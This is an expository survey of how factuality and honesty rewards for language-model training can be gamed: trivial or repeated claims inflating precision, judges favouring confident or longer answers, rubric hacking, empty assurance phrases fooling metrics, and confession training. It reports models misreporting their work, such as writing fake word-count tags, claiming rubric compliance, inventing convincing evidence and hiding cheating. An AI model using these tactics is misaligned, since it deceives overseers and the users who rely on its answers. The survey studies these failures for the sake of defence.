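In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed that a biography of Joe Biden could get perfect factual precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. To test how far models could exploit this, they wrote a few sample biographies in two styles. One style gave only obvious facts, while the other repeated easy facts and listed alternatives for uncertain ones. They had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produce more examples of each, then fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, to write in these styles.

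Their remedy, Core, selects claims after the fact-checker has split up the text and before it looks for evidence. It works in three steps:

1. The user or a language model lists statements that are true of almost anyone in the domain, such as "is a person", "breathes" and "is famous".
2. A classifier estimates how probable each claim is given those statements. The claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability, so surprising claims weigh more. Core removes claims that follow from the list.
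3. An optimizer picks the set of claims with the highest total weight, on the condition that no claim in the set implies another. A further condition limits how many claims may misrepresent the original text.

If a text has been split into "Michael Collins was a pilot" and "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969", Core keeps only the longer claim. It can also stop a model from earning credit by listing alternatives. A model that says both "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails" would get one claim out of two right, but Core selects the combined claim that the coin lands both ways, which is false.

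The table shows factual precision on biographies, in percent.

| Model and style | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Mistral, trivial facts | 83.0 | 36.2 | 84.8 | 29.6 |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0 | 21.9 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2 | 0.7 | 70.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4 | 5.4 | 36.0 | 4.4 |

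Without Core, GPT-2 scored 28 points higher on FActScore than the ordinary Mistral model, even though its output conveyed almost nothing. Repetition helped GPT-2 less, probably because a model has to produce a true claim before it can repeat one. In another test, the team falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added filler. With enough filler, the falsified biographies had higher FActScores than the originals, but this never happened when Core was applied.

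Core lowered the scores of ordinary answers only slightly on biographies, but from 83.4% to 71.3% on medical questions. The fine-tuned models had also learned to imitate filler rather than to raise a Core-adjusted score, so these results don't show how well Core would work as a training reward.

Core also does little to penalize coarse claims. The weights determine which claims it selects, but each selected claim counts equally. If a biography gives the century of the architect's birth but no date, the century still earns full credit. Core does handle repetition, which remains a weakness of other graders. Amatya and colleagues found in October 2026 that VeriScore still credited repeated claims.

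### What to do with a claim nobody can check

A reward can penalize uncheckable claims instead of dropping them. The claim-checking prompt in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives 1 to a supported claim and −1 to an unsupported one or to anything vague or general. A judge that follows this prompt literally will also give −1 to "born in the nineteenth century". An exact date with probability p of being supported has an expected score of 2p − 1, which is never below −1, so a model that knows only the century would do at least as well by inventing a date.

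Another option is to give uncheckable claims partial credit. *Nomad* (2026), a system that writes research reports, scores a claim 0.25 out of 1 if it has a citation but the grader can't retrieve the source, because a missing source isn't a contradiction. That is fair to an honest writer, but if the score were used as a training reward, it would reward a model more for citing an unreachable source than for citing one that contradicts the claim.

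*Nomad*'s label covers claims whose evidence is missing, not claims that no evidence could settle. *LLMpedia* (2026) separates missing evidence from contradiction with the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient", and under its prompt a lack of evidence never counts as refutation. In practice, vagueness and missing evidence can be hard to tell apart. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that a named journal published a systematic review in 2019 on sex differences in the effects of nicotine. The claim looks precise, but their annotators found it too general to verify because it doesn't identify the review.

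A grader can also score verifiability directly. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) requires claims to be specific, unambiguous and free of vague terms, which should exclude "widely seen as influential". But its criteria accept any claim that states its own condition, in the form "If X were to happen, then Y would occur". A model trained to meet them could write "If the light had stayed on, fewer ships would have sunk", which no one could confirm from an archive.

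Developers also have to decide how to score an answer that contains no checkable claims. Amatya and colleagues' model trained with FAITH gave extremely short answers. Its precision on general factual questions was 10.1% when answers without checkable claims counted as zero, and 78.1% when they were left out of the average.

Penalizing all uncheckable text would lower the reward for a lot of good writing. According to the extraction guidelines in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), a sentence that introduces a list usually contains no verifiable claim, but most readers would still want it. Song and colleagues found about two verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies but 0.03 in its creative stories. A penalty therefore makes sense only for prompts that ask for facts.

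It may be simpler to give uncheckable claims no reward and penalize missing information. With the checklists that Li, Wang and colleagues used, a biography that praises the architect's influence but omits his date of birth has lower recall. Another option is to multiply the whole reward by a check for substance, as covered below with honesty rewards.

Rewarding a model for the number of claims it makes is a weaker way to discourage vagueness. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model learned to avoid errors by giving brief, uninformative answers. Rewarding it for the number of claims relative to the original model's answer made it more verbose but didn't resolve the conflict between informativeness and accuracy. A claim that gives only the century of an event also counts the same as one that gives the date.

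### Measuring how much a claim says

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) introduced an early measure, GRANOLA, which compares an answer with a list of correct answers ordered from most to least specific. For the author of *The Golden Gate*, the list runs from "Alistair MacLean" through "a Scottish novelist" to "a novelist". A grader can then mark a general answer correct while recording that it is less informative.

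Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure information without such a list. They ask how many entities of the same type the claim would fit. Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. If N is the number of people and n the number who fit the claim, its information is

1 − log n / log N.

This gives about 0.39 for "born in London", 0.28 for "born in England" and zero for "is a person".

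We can also express the same counts in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. "Born in London" carries log₂(N/n), or about 9.2 bits, and "born in England" about 6.5. Adding the two would double count, because someone born in London was also born in England. Core's rule against selecting a claim that another one implies would prevent this.

The measure depends on what Wikidata records, and it treats all people as equally likely. A more serious problem for training is that it rewards rarity rather than usefulness. The serial number on the lighthouse door would carry far more bits than the year the lighthouse opened. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), people labeled claims for importance as well as truth. When two more annotators labeled a sample of 50 claims, all the importance labels agreed for 96% of them. People can apparently judge importance consistently,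 at least on a small sample, but during training a judge model would have to do it.

### How large the penalty for an error should be

Once a claim has a value in bits, a developer can weigh detail against the risk of error. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Information if right | 10 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of being right | 60% | 99% |
| Expected precision | 0.60 | 0.99 |
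| Expected bits, no penalty for errors | 6 | 1.98 |
| Expected bits, 20-bit penalty per error | −2 | 1.78 |

Claim B scores higher on precision, although it contains little information. On expected information, claim A scores about three times as high as claim B. With a penalty of 20 bits per error, claim A loses 0.4 × 20 = 8 bits on average and claim B loses only 0.2, which puts claim B ahead. Claim B scores higher whenever the penalty is above about 10.3 bits.

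A claim with b bits of information and probability p of being right has an expected reward of pb − (1 − p)λ, where λ is the penalty for being wrong. This is positive when p is above λ/(b + λ). With a 20-bit penalty, a 10-bit claim needs a 67% chance of being right and a 2-bit claim needs 91%. The size of the penalty therefore determines how much detail the model gives up for a better chance of being right.

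*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) uses a scale of this kind to evaluate answers about people's dates of birth and death. It measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much each answer narrows a 1,000-year window. A correct century scores about 0.18, a correct year 0.54 and an exact date 1. Giving no answer scores 0. An error scores −1, which cancels out one exact date, worth about 18.5 bits.

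They trained models by supervised fine-tuning, without a reward. For each question, they sampled 20 answers and found the most precise date that at least 16 agreed on. The model then learned to give that date, or to say "I don't know" if the answers had too little in common. The table compares this with rounding every date to the century for the smallest model and to the year for the others. They chose those levels after seeing the test results, to give rounding its best possible average score. Scores are multiplied by 100.

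| Model | Measure | Untrained | Rounded | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5, 1.2 billion parameters | Accuracy | 13.8% | 87.1% | 56.0% |
| | Score | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3, 3 billion | Accuracy | 38.4% | 74.5% | 69.5% |
| | Score | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Accuracy | 61.0% | 84.0% | 70.1% |
| | Score | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | Accuracy | 50.0% | 83.3% | 62.6% |
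| | Score | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

Rounding is more accurate than fine-tuning for all four models. On the measure that counts information, fine-tuning is clearly better for Ministral and Qwen, the two methods are level for LFM2.5, and rounding is better for Gemma.

If a scoring rule always puts avoiding errors first, an almost empty answer is hard to beat. On questions about other topics, Ellinger and Groh ranked correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above errors, and compared precision only when both answers were correct. Under that rule, a generic reply such as "an author" won more often than it lost against every model, trained or untrained.

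### A training reward for precise answers

In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) give correct answers a higher reward when they are more informative. Each training question has a ranked list of correct answers, with the most informative at level 1. A correct answer at level j earns 1/√j, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. Before applying this reward, they fine-tuned the model to replace its correct but coarse answers with more informative ones and its wrong answers with "I don't know".

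They used this reward to train the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with reinforcement learning. Accuracy on GRANOLA's questions rose from 45.1% to 52.1%, and the informativeness score rose from 37.5 to 52.4. On TriviaQA, a separate dataset, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 48.1% to 61.5%, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 48.1% to 43.0% because the model abstained more. Training on preference pairs built from the same reward worked about as well, so they used only that method for larger models.

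The reward depends on an answer's rank, not on how much information it gives. "A novelist" is at level 3 for *The Golden Gate*, so it gets a reward of 0.58, although it tells the reader almost nothing about who wrote the book. A model that assigns probability 1 to "a novelist" maximizes its expected reward by naming an author only if that author's probability is above 79%, and by never abstaining. A scale based on bits of information would reward the generic answer much less.

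The reward also needs a ranked list of answers for every question, and ranking answers automatically is difficult. When Ellinger and Groh asked two people which of two answers was more precise, they agreed on only 68% of 200 pairs. A dedicated automatic measure matched the final human labels less closely than word count did. A reward built on such measures could teach a model to write longer answers instead of more precise ones. This may have happened in *InFact* even with ranked lists. In 13% of the 200 errors Cohen and colleagues examined from their models, the answer was much longer than the original model's. They suspect that the models had learned to treat length as a sign of information.

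### When vagueness has an exact score

If a question has a fixed set of possible answers, a vague claim amounts to a probability distribution over that set. A proper scoring rule can score that distribution, so the developer doesn't need to choose a penalty for vagueness.

Suppose everyone knows that the Cape Orrin lighthouse opened between 1901 and 2000. The model gives 1911 a 60% chance, the other years of the 1910s a combined 35%, and the rest of the century 5%. The table shows how many bits each of four answers gains on average under the log score, compared with an even spread across the century. To score an answer, we convert it into probabilities for all 100 years, spreading evenly whatever the answer leaves open.

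| Answer | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| "In the twentieth century" | 0 bits |
| "In the 1910s", 95% confident | 2.88 bits |
| "In 1911", 60% confident | 3.02 bits |
| "In the 1910s", 95% confident, "and probably in 1911", 60% confident | 4.02 bits |

The trivial answer earns no reward, and the model does best by stating everything it believes, both general and specific. The penalty for an error grows as the answer leaves less probability for the truth.

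Open-ended prose rarely comes with a set of alternatives to score. The phrase "widely seen as influential", for example, has no list of alternatives, and no outcome would show which one was true. Even when a question has a definite answer, listing and scoring every possible answer is generally impractical if there are very many, as Damani and colleagues note. The writer of a biography also chooses which questions to answer, so a scoring rule again rewards choosing the obvious ones. Band and colleagues' simulated reader avoids this by using the text to answer a question that the model didn't choose.

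In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) sampled 100 answers to each question from the model, grouped those with the same meaning, and started a set with the most common group. They then added the groups closest to it and had GPT-4o write a claim covering each larger set. For the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman, "Kyiv" became "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine". Accuracy rose as the sets grew. The sets contain only answers the model gave, so they may leave out the correct one.

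### When a coarse answer is the right one

Models should not be trained to be as precise as possible, because a coarse answer is often the most accurate account of what a model knows. Ellinger and Groh give the example of sampled answers that disagree on Einstein's birthday but all put it in 1879. Answering with the year keeps the information the samples agree on, which would be lost if the model abstained. Sometimes the historical record is itself imprecise. For some ancient figures, Ellinger and Groh's reference data gave only a century, so they counted any exact date as an error.

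Goren and colleagues tested whether making doubtful claims in long answers less specific works better than deleting them. Their system splits an answer into claims, prompts the model for its confidence in each, and replaces doubtful claims with the most specific version that clears a confidence threshold. On biographies, this lowered the error rate, averaged across different amounts of retained information, by about 21% compared with deletion, and by 36% for GPT-5.2. Readers and judge models generally preferred the revised answers to the originals.

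The motivating example is a 2023 demonstration in which Google's Bard chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Without "very first", the claim would have been true and still worth making.

A reward should therefore score a correct coarse answer below a correct precise one, but above an error or an empty answer. It should also lead the model to give coarse answers only when it is unsure. On all three sets of questions outside the training topics, the four models that Ellinger and Groh fine-tuned gave coarser answers more often where they had been less confident before fine-tuning.

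Jiang, Liu and Van Durme's trained rewriter can adjust how specific a claim is appropriately, but it can also make the claim too vague. It left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every confidence level they show. For a man named Miguel Díaz, it shortened the birthdate "May 8, 1994" to "the year 1994" when the required confidence was moderate. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

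## Judges that prefer confident and longer answers

Checking claims against documents is slow, and requests for advice or explanations often have no answer key. Many training runs therefore rely on a judge's opinion of the whole answer. The judge may be a person, a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) or a general language model told to grade answers. A judge that sees only the text can't tell whether "It opened in 1907, without question" is true, but the confident tone may still raise the score. Training then pushes the model toward that tone, whether or not its answers improve.

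### How training amplifies a small preference

A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Its training minimizes ln(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ is the score of the preferred answer and r₂ is the score of the other. If people choose the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when the more confident answer scores ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher.

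Reinforcement learning can turn this mild preference into a strong one. With a KL penalty of weight β, the policy that maximizes the objective multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. At β = 0.1, a score difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a confident tone by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A tone that the reference model used in 10% of its answers would then appear in about 87%. Training may stop short of that optimum, but a smaller β makes the optimum more extreme.

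*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) traced much of chatbots' overconfidence to training on human feedback, and found that the people who labeled preference data were biased against expressions of uncertainty. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw the opening words of an AI's answer to a hard trivia question and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on the AI about 90% of the time after a confident opening, and about as often after a plain one such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time.

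An assertive tone can also make raters miss mistakes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that raters were less likely to report errors in more assertive answers. They also rated more assertive answers higher for quality, but that correlation is harder to interpret because good answers may sound more assertive.

### Reward models that favor high stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two answers were identical except for this score, the reward models consistently favored the version with the higher score, even if the answer was the worse of the original pair.

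The team tried two repairs. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on matched copies of each answer, teaching it to prefer high confidence on the better answer and low confidence on the worse one. The second, PPO-C, removes the stated confidence before the reward model scores the answer, then sets the reward to

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

where r is the score without the confidence, m is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. High confidence therefore raises the reward only if the answer scores above average.

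The table averages results over six datasets for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 when it answered without reasoning first. The third column compares right answers with wrong ones, and 50% is chance.

| Training | Calibration error | Right answer has higher confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 55% | 51% |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.41 | 55% | 54% |
| Ordinary reward model, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.46 | 51% | 54% |
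| PPO-M | 0.37 | 56% | 54% |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 54% | 54% |

The third row shows the amplification most directly. Once the biased reward model could score stated confidence, calibration worsened and confidence had almost no relation to correctness. Both repairs reduced calibration error, probably mainly by lowering confidence overall, but confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

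PPO-C isn't a proper scoring rule. The model gets the most reward by exaggerating its confidence, as it would under a penalty on the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. Under PPO-C, its best strategy is to state 100% confidence when it expects an above-average score and 0% otherwise. Neither repair uses an answer key, so a persuasive wrong answer can still earn a reward for high confidence.

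The bias persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark. All five preferred wrong answers stated plainly to wrong answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the hedge was on the correct answer instead, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

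Their fix also uses matched pairs, but it needs no retraining. They average the reward model's internal activations separately over hedged and plain answers, then scale the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get a direction p. They then replace each activation h with h − α(p·h)p, which, when α = 1, removes the part of h that lies along p. This change reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models.

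The same method had mixed results when answers carried a label of low, medium or high confidence. In a reward model based on Qwen3-8B, the correlation between the preferred label and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39. In the best-calibrated model, a Llama-based one, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13. That model's preference for confidence already partly correlated with correctness, so removing it discarded useful information. Setting α to 0.5 avoided the loss, but a developer needs answers of known correctness to find the right setting.

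### Judge models that mark down doubt

A judge model can penalize replies that express uncertainty even when it is given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that gives judges a question, a reference answer and a reply to mark as correct or incorrect. Each reply comes in plain, sure ("I am confident that") and unsure ("I'm not sure, but") versions with the same content. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's replies that each judge accepted.

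| Judge | Right, plain | Right, sure | Right, unsure | Wrong, plain | Wrong, unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 11.4 |

Every judge rated plain correct answers at least as highly as correct answers with confident phrases such as "without question". A model trained against most of these judges would therefore gain from dropping its hedges but not from adding such phrases.

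If GPT-4o's verdict were the reward, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, expressing doubt would lower the expected reward by 0.19 for a right answer and 0.065 for a wrong one. The model being trained would therefore do best by never expressing doubt, even when its answer was certain to be wrong.

Some penalty for doubt is reasonable, because a plain right answer is more useful than a hedged one, but the penalty is a problem when it makes a judge reject right answers or prefer a confident error. In another test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. After the team added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers, this fell to 22.8%. Changing the judge's prompt helped only partly.

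Unsure wording hardly affected people doing the same marking task. Nine annotators, in three groups, correctly marked 87.3% of plain replies and 87.0% of unsure ones. Zhou and colleagues found human bias in a different task, choosing the better of two answers. People may ignore tone when they compare a reply with a known answer, but treat it as a sign of quality when they don't have one.

Later tests still find that judges are biased. In a small hiring experiment, *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) compared confident and hedged interview answers with identical technical content. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model praised five of the 11 confident answers for exceptional competency or deep understanding, but did not credit any hedged answer with clear understanding. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested a wider range of biases and found that even strong judges, such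 as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several.

### When people are the judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's errors harder for people to spot. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They trained one version against a general reward model, based on people's votes between chatbots, and another against a reward model specific to the task. In a second task, a different model wrote programs and earned a reward when they passed the two simplest tests.

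The team hired 35 people to judge the answers, giving them three minutes and access to the story, and 10 students to judge the programs in ten minutes each. Training barely improved the outputs' correctness, but people then approved them more often and judged them less accurately.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
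| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People put at least as much effort into judging the model's answers after it was trained. They used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs. The trained model had learned to invent more convincing evidence, including statistics, and to argue more consistently for wrong answers.

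A later critique on the ICLR Blogposts site, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the setup. The reward models for the question-answering task were not given the story, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The policy was given a version cut so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer.

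The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, but restored the text for both models and switched to the newer Llama 3.1 with written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

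In a reply included in a LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues argue that withholding the story imitates real supervisors who have no time to check long documents, and that many developers also cut long inputs. The original human results remain evidence that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. But they come from training in which neither the model nor its judge could usually determine the answer, so they are weak evidence about training with adequate information.

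### Whether newer judges still favor length

A longer answer may be better because it is more complete, so a test of length bias has to separate useful content from filler. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used two sets of answer pairs. In one, the longer answer added only filler, and in the other, the shorter answer was incomplete. Three of five judges, one of them a Llama model, favored the answers with filler, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned toward the shorter answer at −0.12. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was the only complete one.

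Results also depend on the judge and the test. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that a judge without a reasoning step was only about 74% consistent when the test varied length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) finds a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested, but warns against assuming the same for other tasks or grading instructions.

Attempts to remove length bias can overcorrect. Fein and colleagues gave reward models a wrong solution to a school math problem along with a correct one, which was either concise (about 170 words) or wordy (about 480). An older reward model favored the wordy solutions. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to discourage verbosity, chose the wrong solution more often when the correct one was wordy.

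Developers can correct for length in the evaluation instead. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes the length-controlled win rate, which models how length affects a judge's preferences and removes that effect. Another method, AdapAlpaca, compares answers of similar length.

The usual remedy in training is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each word. Filler then increases the reward only if it raises the judge's score by more than the penalty, but the same penalty applies to each word of a necessary explanation. Fein and colleagues add that a correction fitted across many prompts may fail to remove the bias among answers to a single prompt, which are what GRPO compares.

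The method used for hedging was also applied to length. Removing a length direction from the reward model's activations cut the average correlation between length and reward within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. This was tested by choosing the best of 64 finished answers. Reinforcement learning searches much more extensively, and could find another feature that the reward model scores too highly.

### Rubrics that reward saying more

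Developers also try to make judges more objective by giving them a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. Tone should matter less because the judge checks each criterion instead of giving a general impression, but an answer that says more still has more chances to meet a criterion.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on medical and science questions. Every 25 steps, they used three stronger judges to check the criteria that the training grader had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker training grader, the share of new medical credits that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders often gave full credit to answers that met only one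 part of a criterion or merely covered the right topic.

A stronger grader didn't solve the problem of length. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which summarizes the experiment, 90.2% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a particular medical fact. With this grader, ratings for completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

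*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make rubrics harder to exploit by randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. Varying the criteria makes it harder for the model to learn a template that fits a fixed list, but if nine-tenths of the criteria reward adding information, most random subsets will reward it too.

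A model can also learn to claim that its answer meets the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that trained models added claims that their own answers were correct, and that the judge could give these answers high scores. The team then had a judge regrade the answers, quoting the text that supported each criterion and giving no credit for such claims alone. Requiring a quotation prevents credit for something the model never wrote, but the quoted statement may still be false.

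### Hiding the tone from the judge

Another remedy is to have a second model rewrite every answer in a neutral style before the judge sees it. PPO-C does a simple version of this by deleting the stated confidence. If the rewriting works, sounding sure does not increase the policy's reward.

Removing hedges before the judge sees an answer also removes doubt that an honest answer should communicate. "It may have opened in 1907" and "It opened in 1907" become the same sentence, so the judge can't reward the model for being unsure when it should be. The developer then needs a separate calibration reward, such as the Brier score, calculated from the original answer.

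Rewriting an answer to remove expressions of certainty and doubt can also change its factual claims. EMBER used GPT-4o for the reverse task, adding such expressions, and then had people check and refine the results. A training run produces too many answers for people to check this way. The policy could also learn to write ambiguous sentences that the rewriting model tends to turn into correct ones.

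### Why evidence alone is not enough

Giving the judge evidence seems the most direct fix. Restoring the stories made a large difference in the critics' version of Wen and colleagues' experiment, but tone still affected EMBER's judges even though they had the reference answer. Phrases that contain no facts can also affect the scores of automatic factuality metrics, which compare a summary with its source document.

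Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, searched for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries. They took the fragment "the document discusses" from these pairs and wrote a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document. They then scored both phrases alone and at the end of real summaries.

Four metrics were easy to manipulate: SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. The phrases alone scored over 0.2 points higher than the original summaries, on scales from 0 to 1. Adding them to the summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error. In one hand-picked example, AlignScore's rating of a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release rose from 0.33 to 0.76. A model trained with such a metric as its reward could learn to end every answer with the same empty assurance.

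GPT-4o-mini, prompted to rate consistency directly, barely responded to the phrases, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to contradict well-known facts, each with one summary that matched the altered article and one that was true but unsupported by it. It scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were unaltered. This error could matter more for recent events or obscure subjects, where the source may be right and the model's knowledge wrong.

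Asking the judge a narrower question leaves less room for an answer's tone and length to affect the verdict. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which evaluates research agents, asks its judge whether a retrieved source supports a particular claim instead of asking for an overall rating, and calibrates the judge through human review. This is a precaution against known biases, but the paper doesn't test whether it removes them. Checking claim by claim also favors easy claims.

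## Rewarding honesty: lie detectors, belief probes and confessions

If a model writes that the Cape Orrin lighthouse opened in 1907, a grader can check a document and find that it opened in 1911. To tell whether the error was a lie or an honest mistake, the grader also needs evidence about what the model believed.

The same problem arises when a model describes its own work. If it says that it checked the date in two archives, a full record of its searches would show whether it did. But records often omit relevant information. For example, a log can show that a program passed its tests, but not whether the model wrote it to solve the problem or only to pass them.

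Developers have looked for the missing evidence either by rewarding the model for reporting its own misconduct or by training a small classifier on its internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text.

### A second answer graded only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model answers as usual and then, prompted by a system message, writes a report called a confession. The confession lists the stated and unstated instructions the answer should have followed, states whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

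The reward model that judges confessions can also be fooled. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they still expect training to favor honest confessions. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that a genuine solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance of getting past the grader, so the model does best by cheating. When it then writes its confession, a false denial also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. If the judge gives a reward of 1 for a report it accepts and verifies a true confession 90% of the time, admitting the cheat has an expected reward of 0.9 and denying it 0.5. Honesty has the higher expected reward whenever the judge verifies true confessions more often than it accepts false denials.

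A true confession should be easy to verify because the model can point to the line of code where it cheated, and the judge has to check only that line. Describing the cheat is also easier for the model than solving the problem.

The argument also depends on keeping the two rewards separate. Suppose cheating has already earned the model 1 point. With separate rewards, its expected total is 1.9 if it admits the cheating and 1.5 if it denies it. If an admission cancelled the first reward, the expected total for admitting would fall to 0.9, and the model would earn more by lying.

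According to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, OpenAI trained the model on confessions 25% of the time, and did not train it on the task itself at those times. The newsletter warns that confessions may become less reliable if developers use them to train away bad behavior. Such training favors models that behave well, but also models that misbehave and don't admit it.

### What confession training achieved

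OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke cheating, invented facts, broken instructions and scheming. Averaged across the tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all its answers. That figure includes answers with no violation, so the model must have failed to confess a larger share of its violations. If it had broken an instruction in a quarter of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess about 18% of its violations.

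The most informative experiment deliberately used a weak judge. The policy had to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, such as a letter from a chef with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. A weaker model that was bad at counting graded both the text and the confession. The policy learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their real length, and the judge became worse at noticing violations as training went on. Even so, the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the policy admitted nearly 100% of its violations.

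Barak and colleagues' argument predicts this, but word counts are a favorable case because even a poor judge has only one sentence to count once a confession says which sentence is too short. A confession that the model misread a contract or gave biased advice may be as hard to check as the original answer.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. The training changed little when the model had behaved well, because most of those confessions were already correct. When the model had misbehaved, its confessions after training were much more likely to name the misconduct as the reason for failing an objective. Before training, they had more often expressed uncertainty about whether the misconduct had happened.

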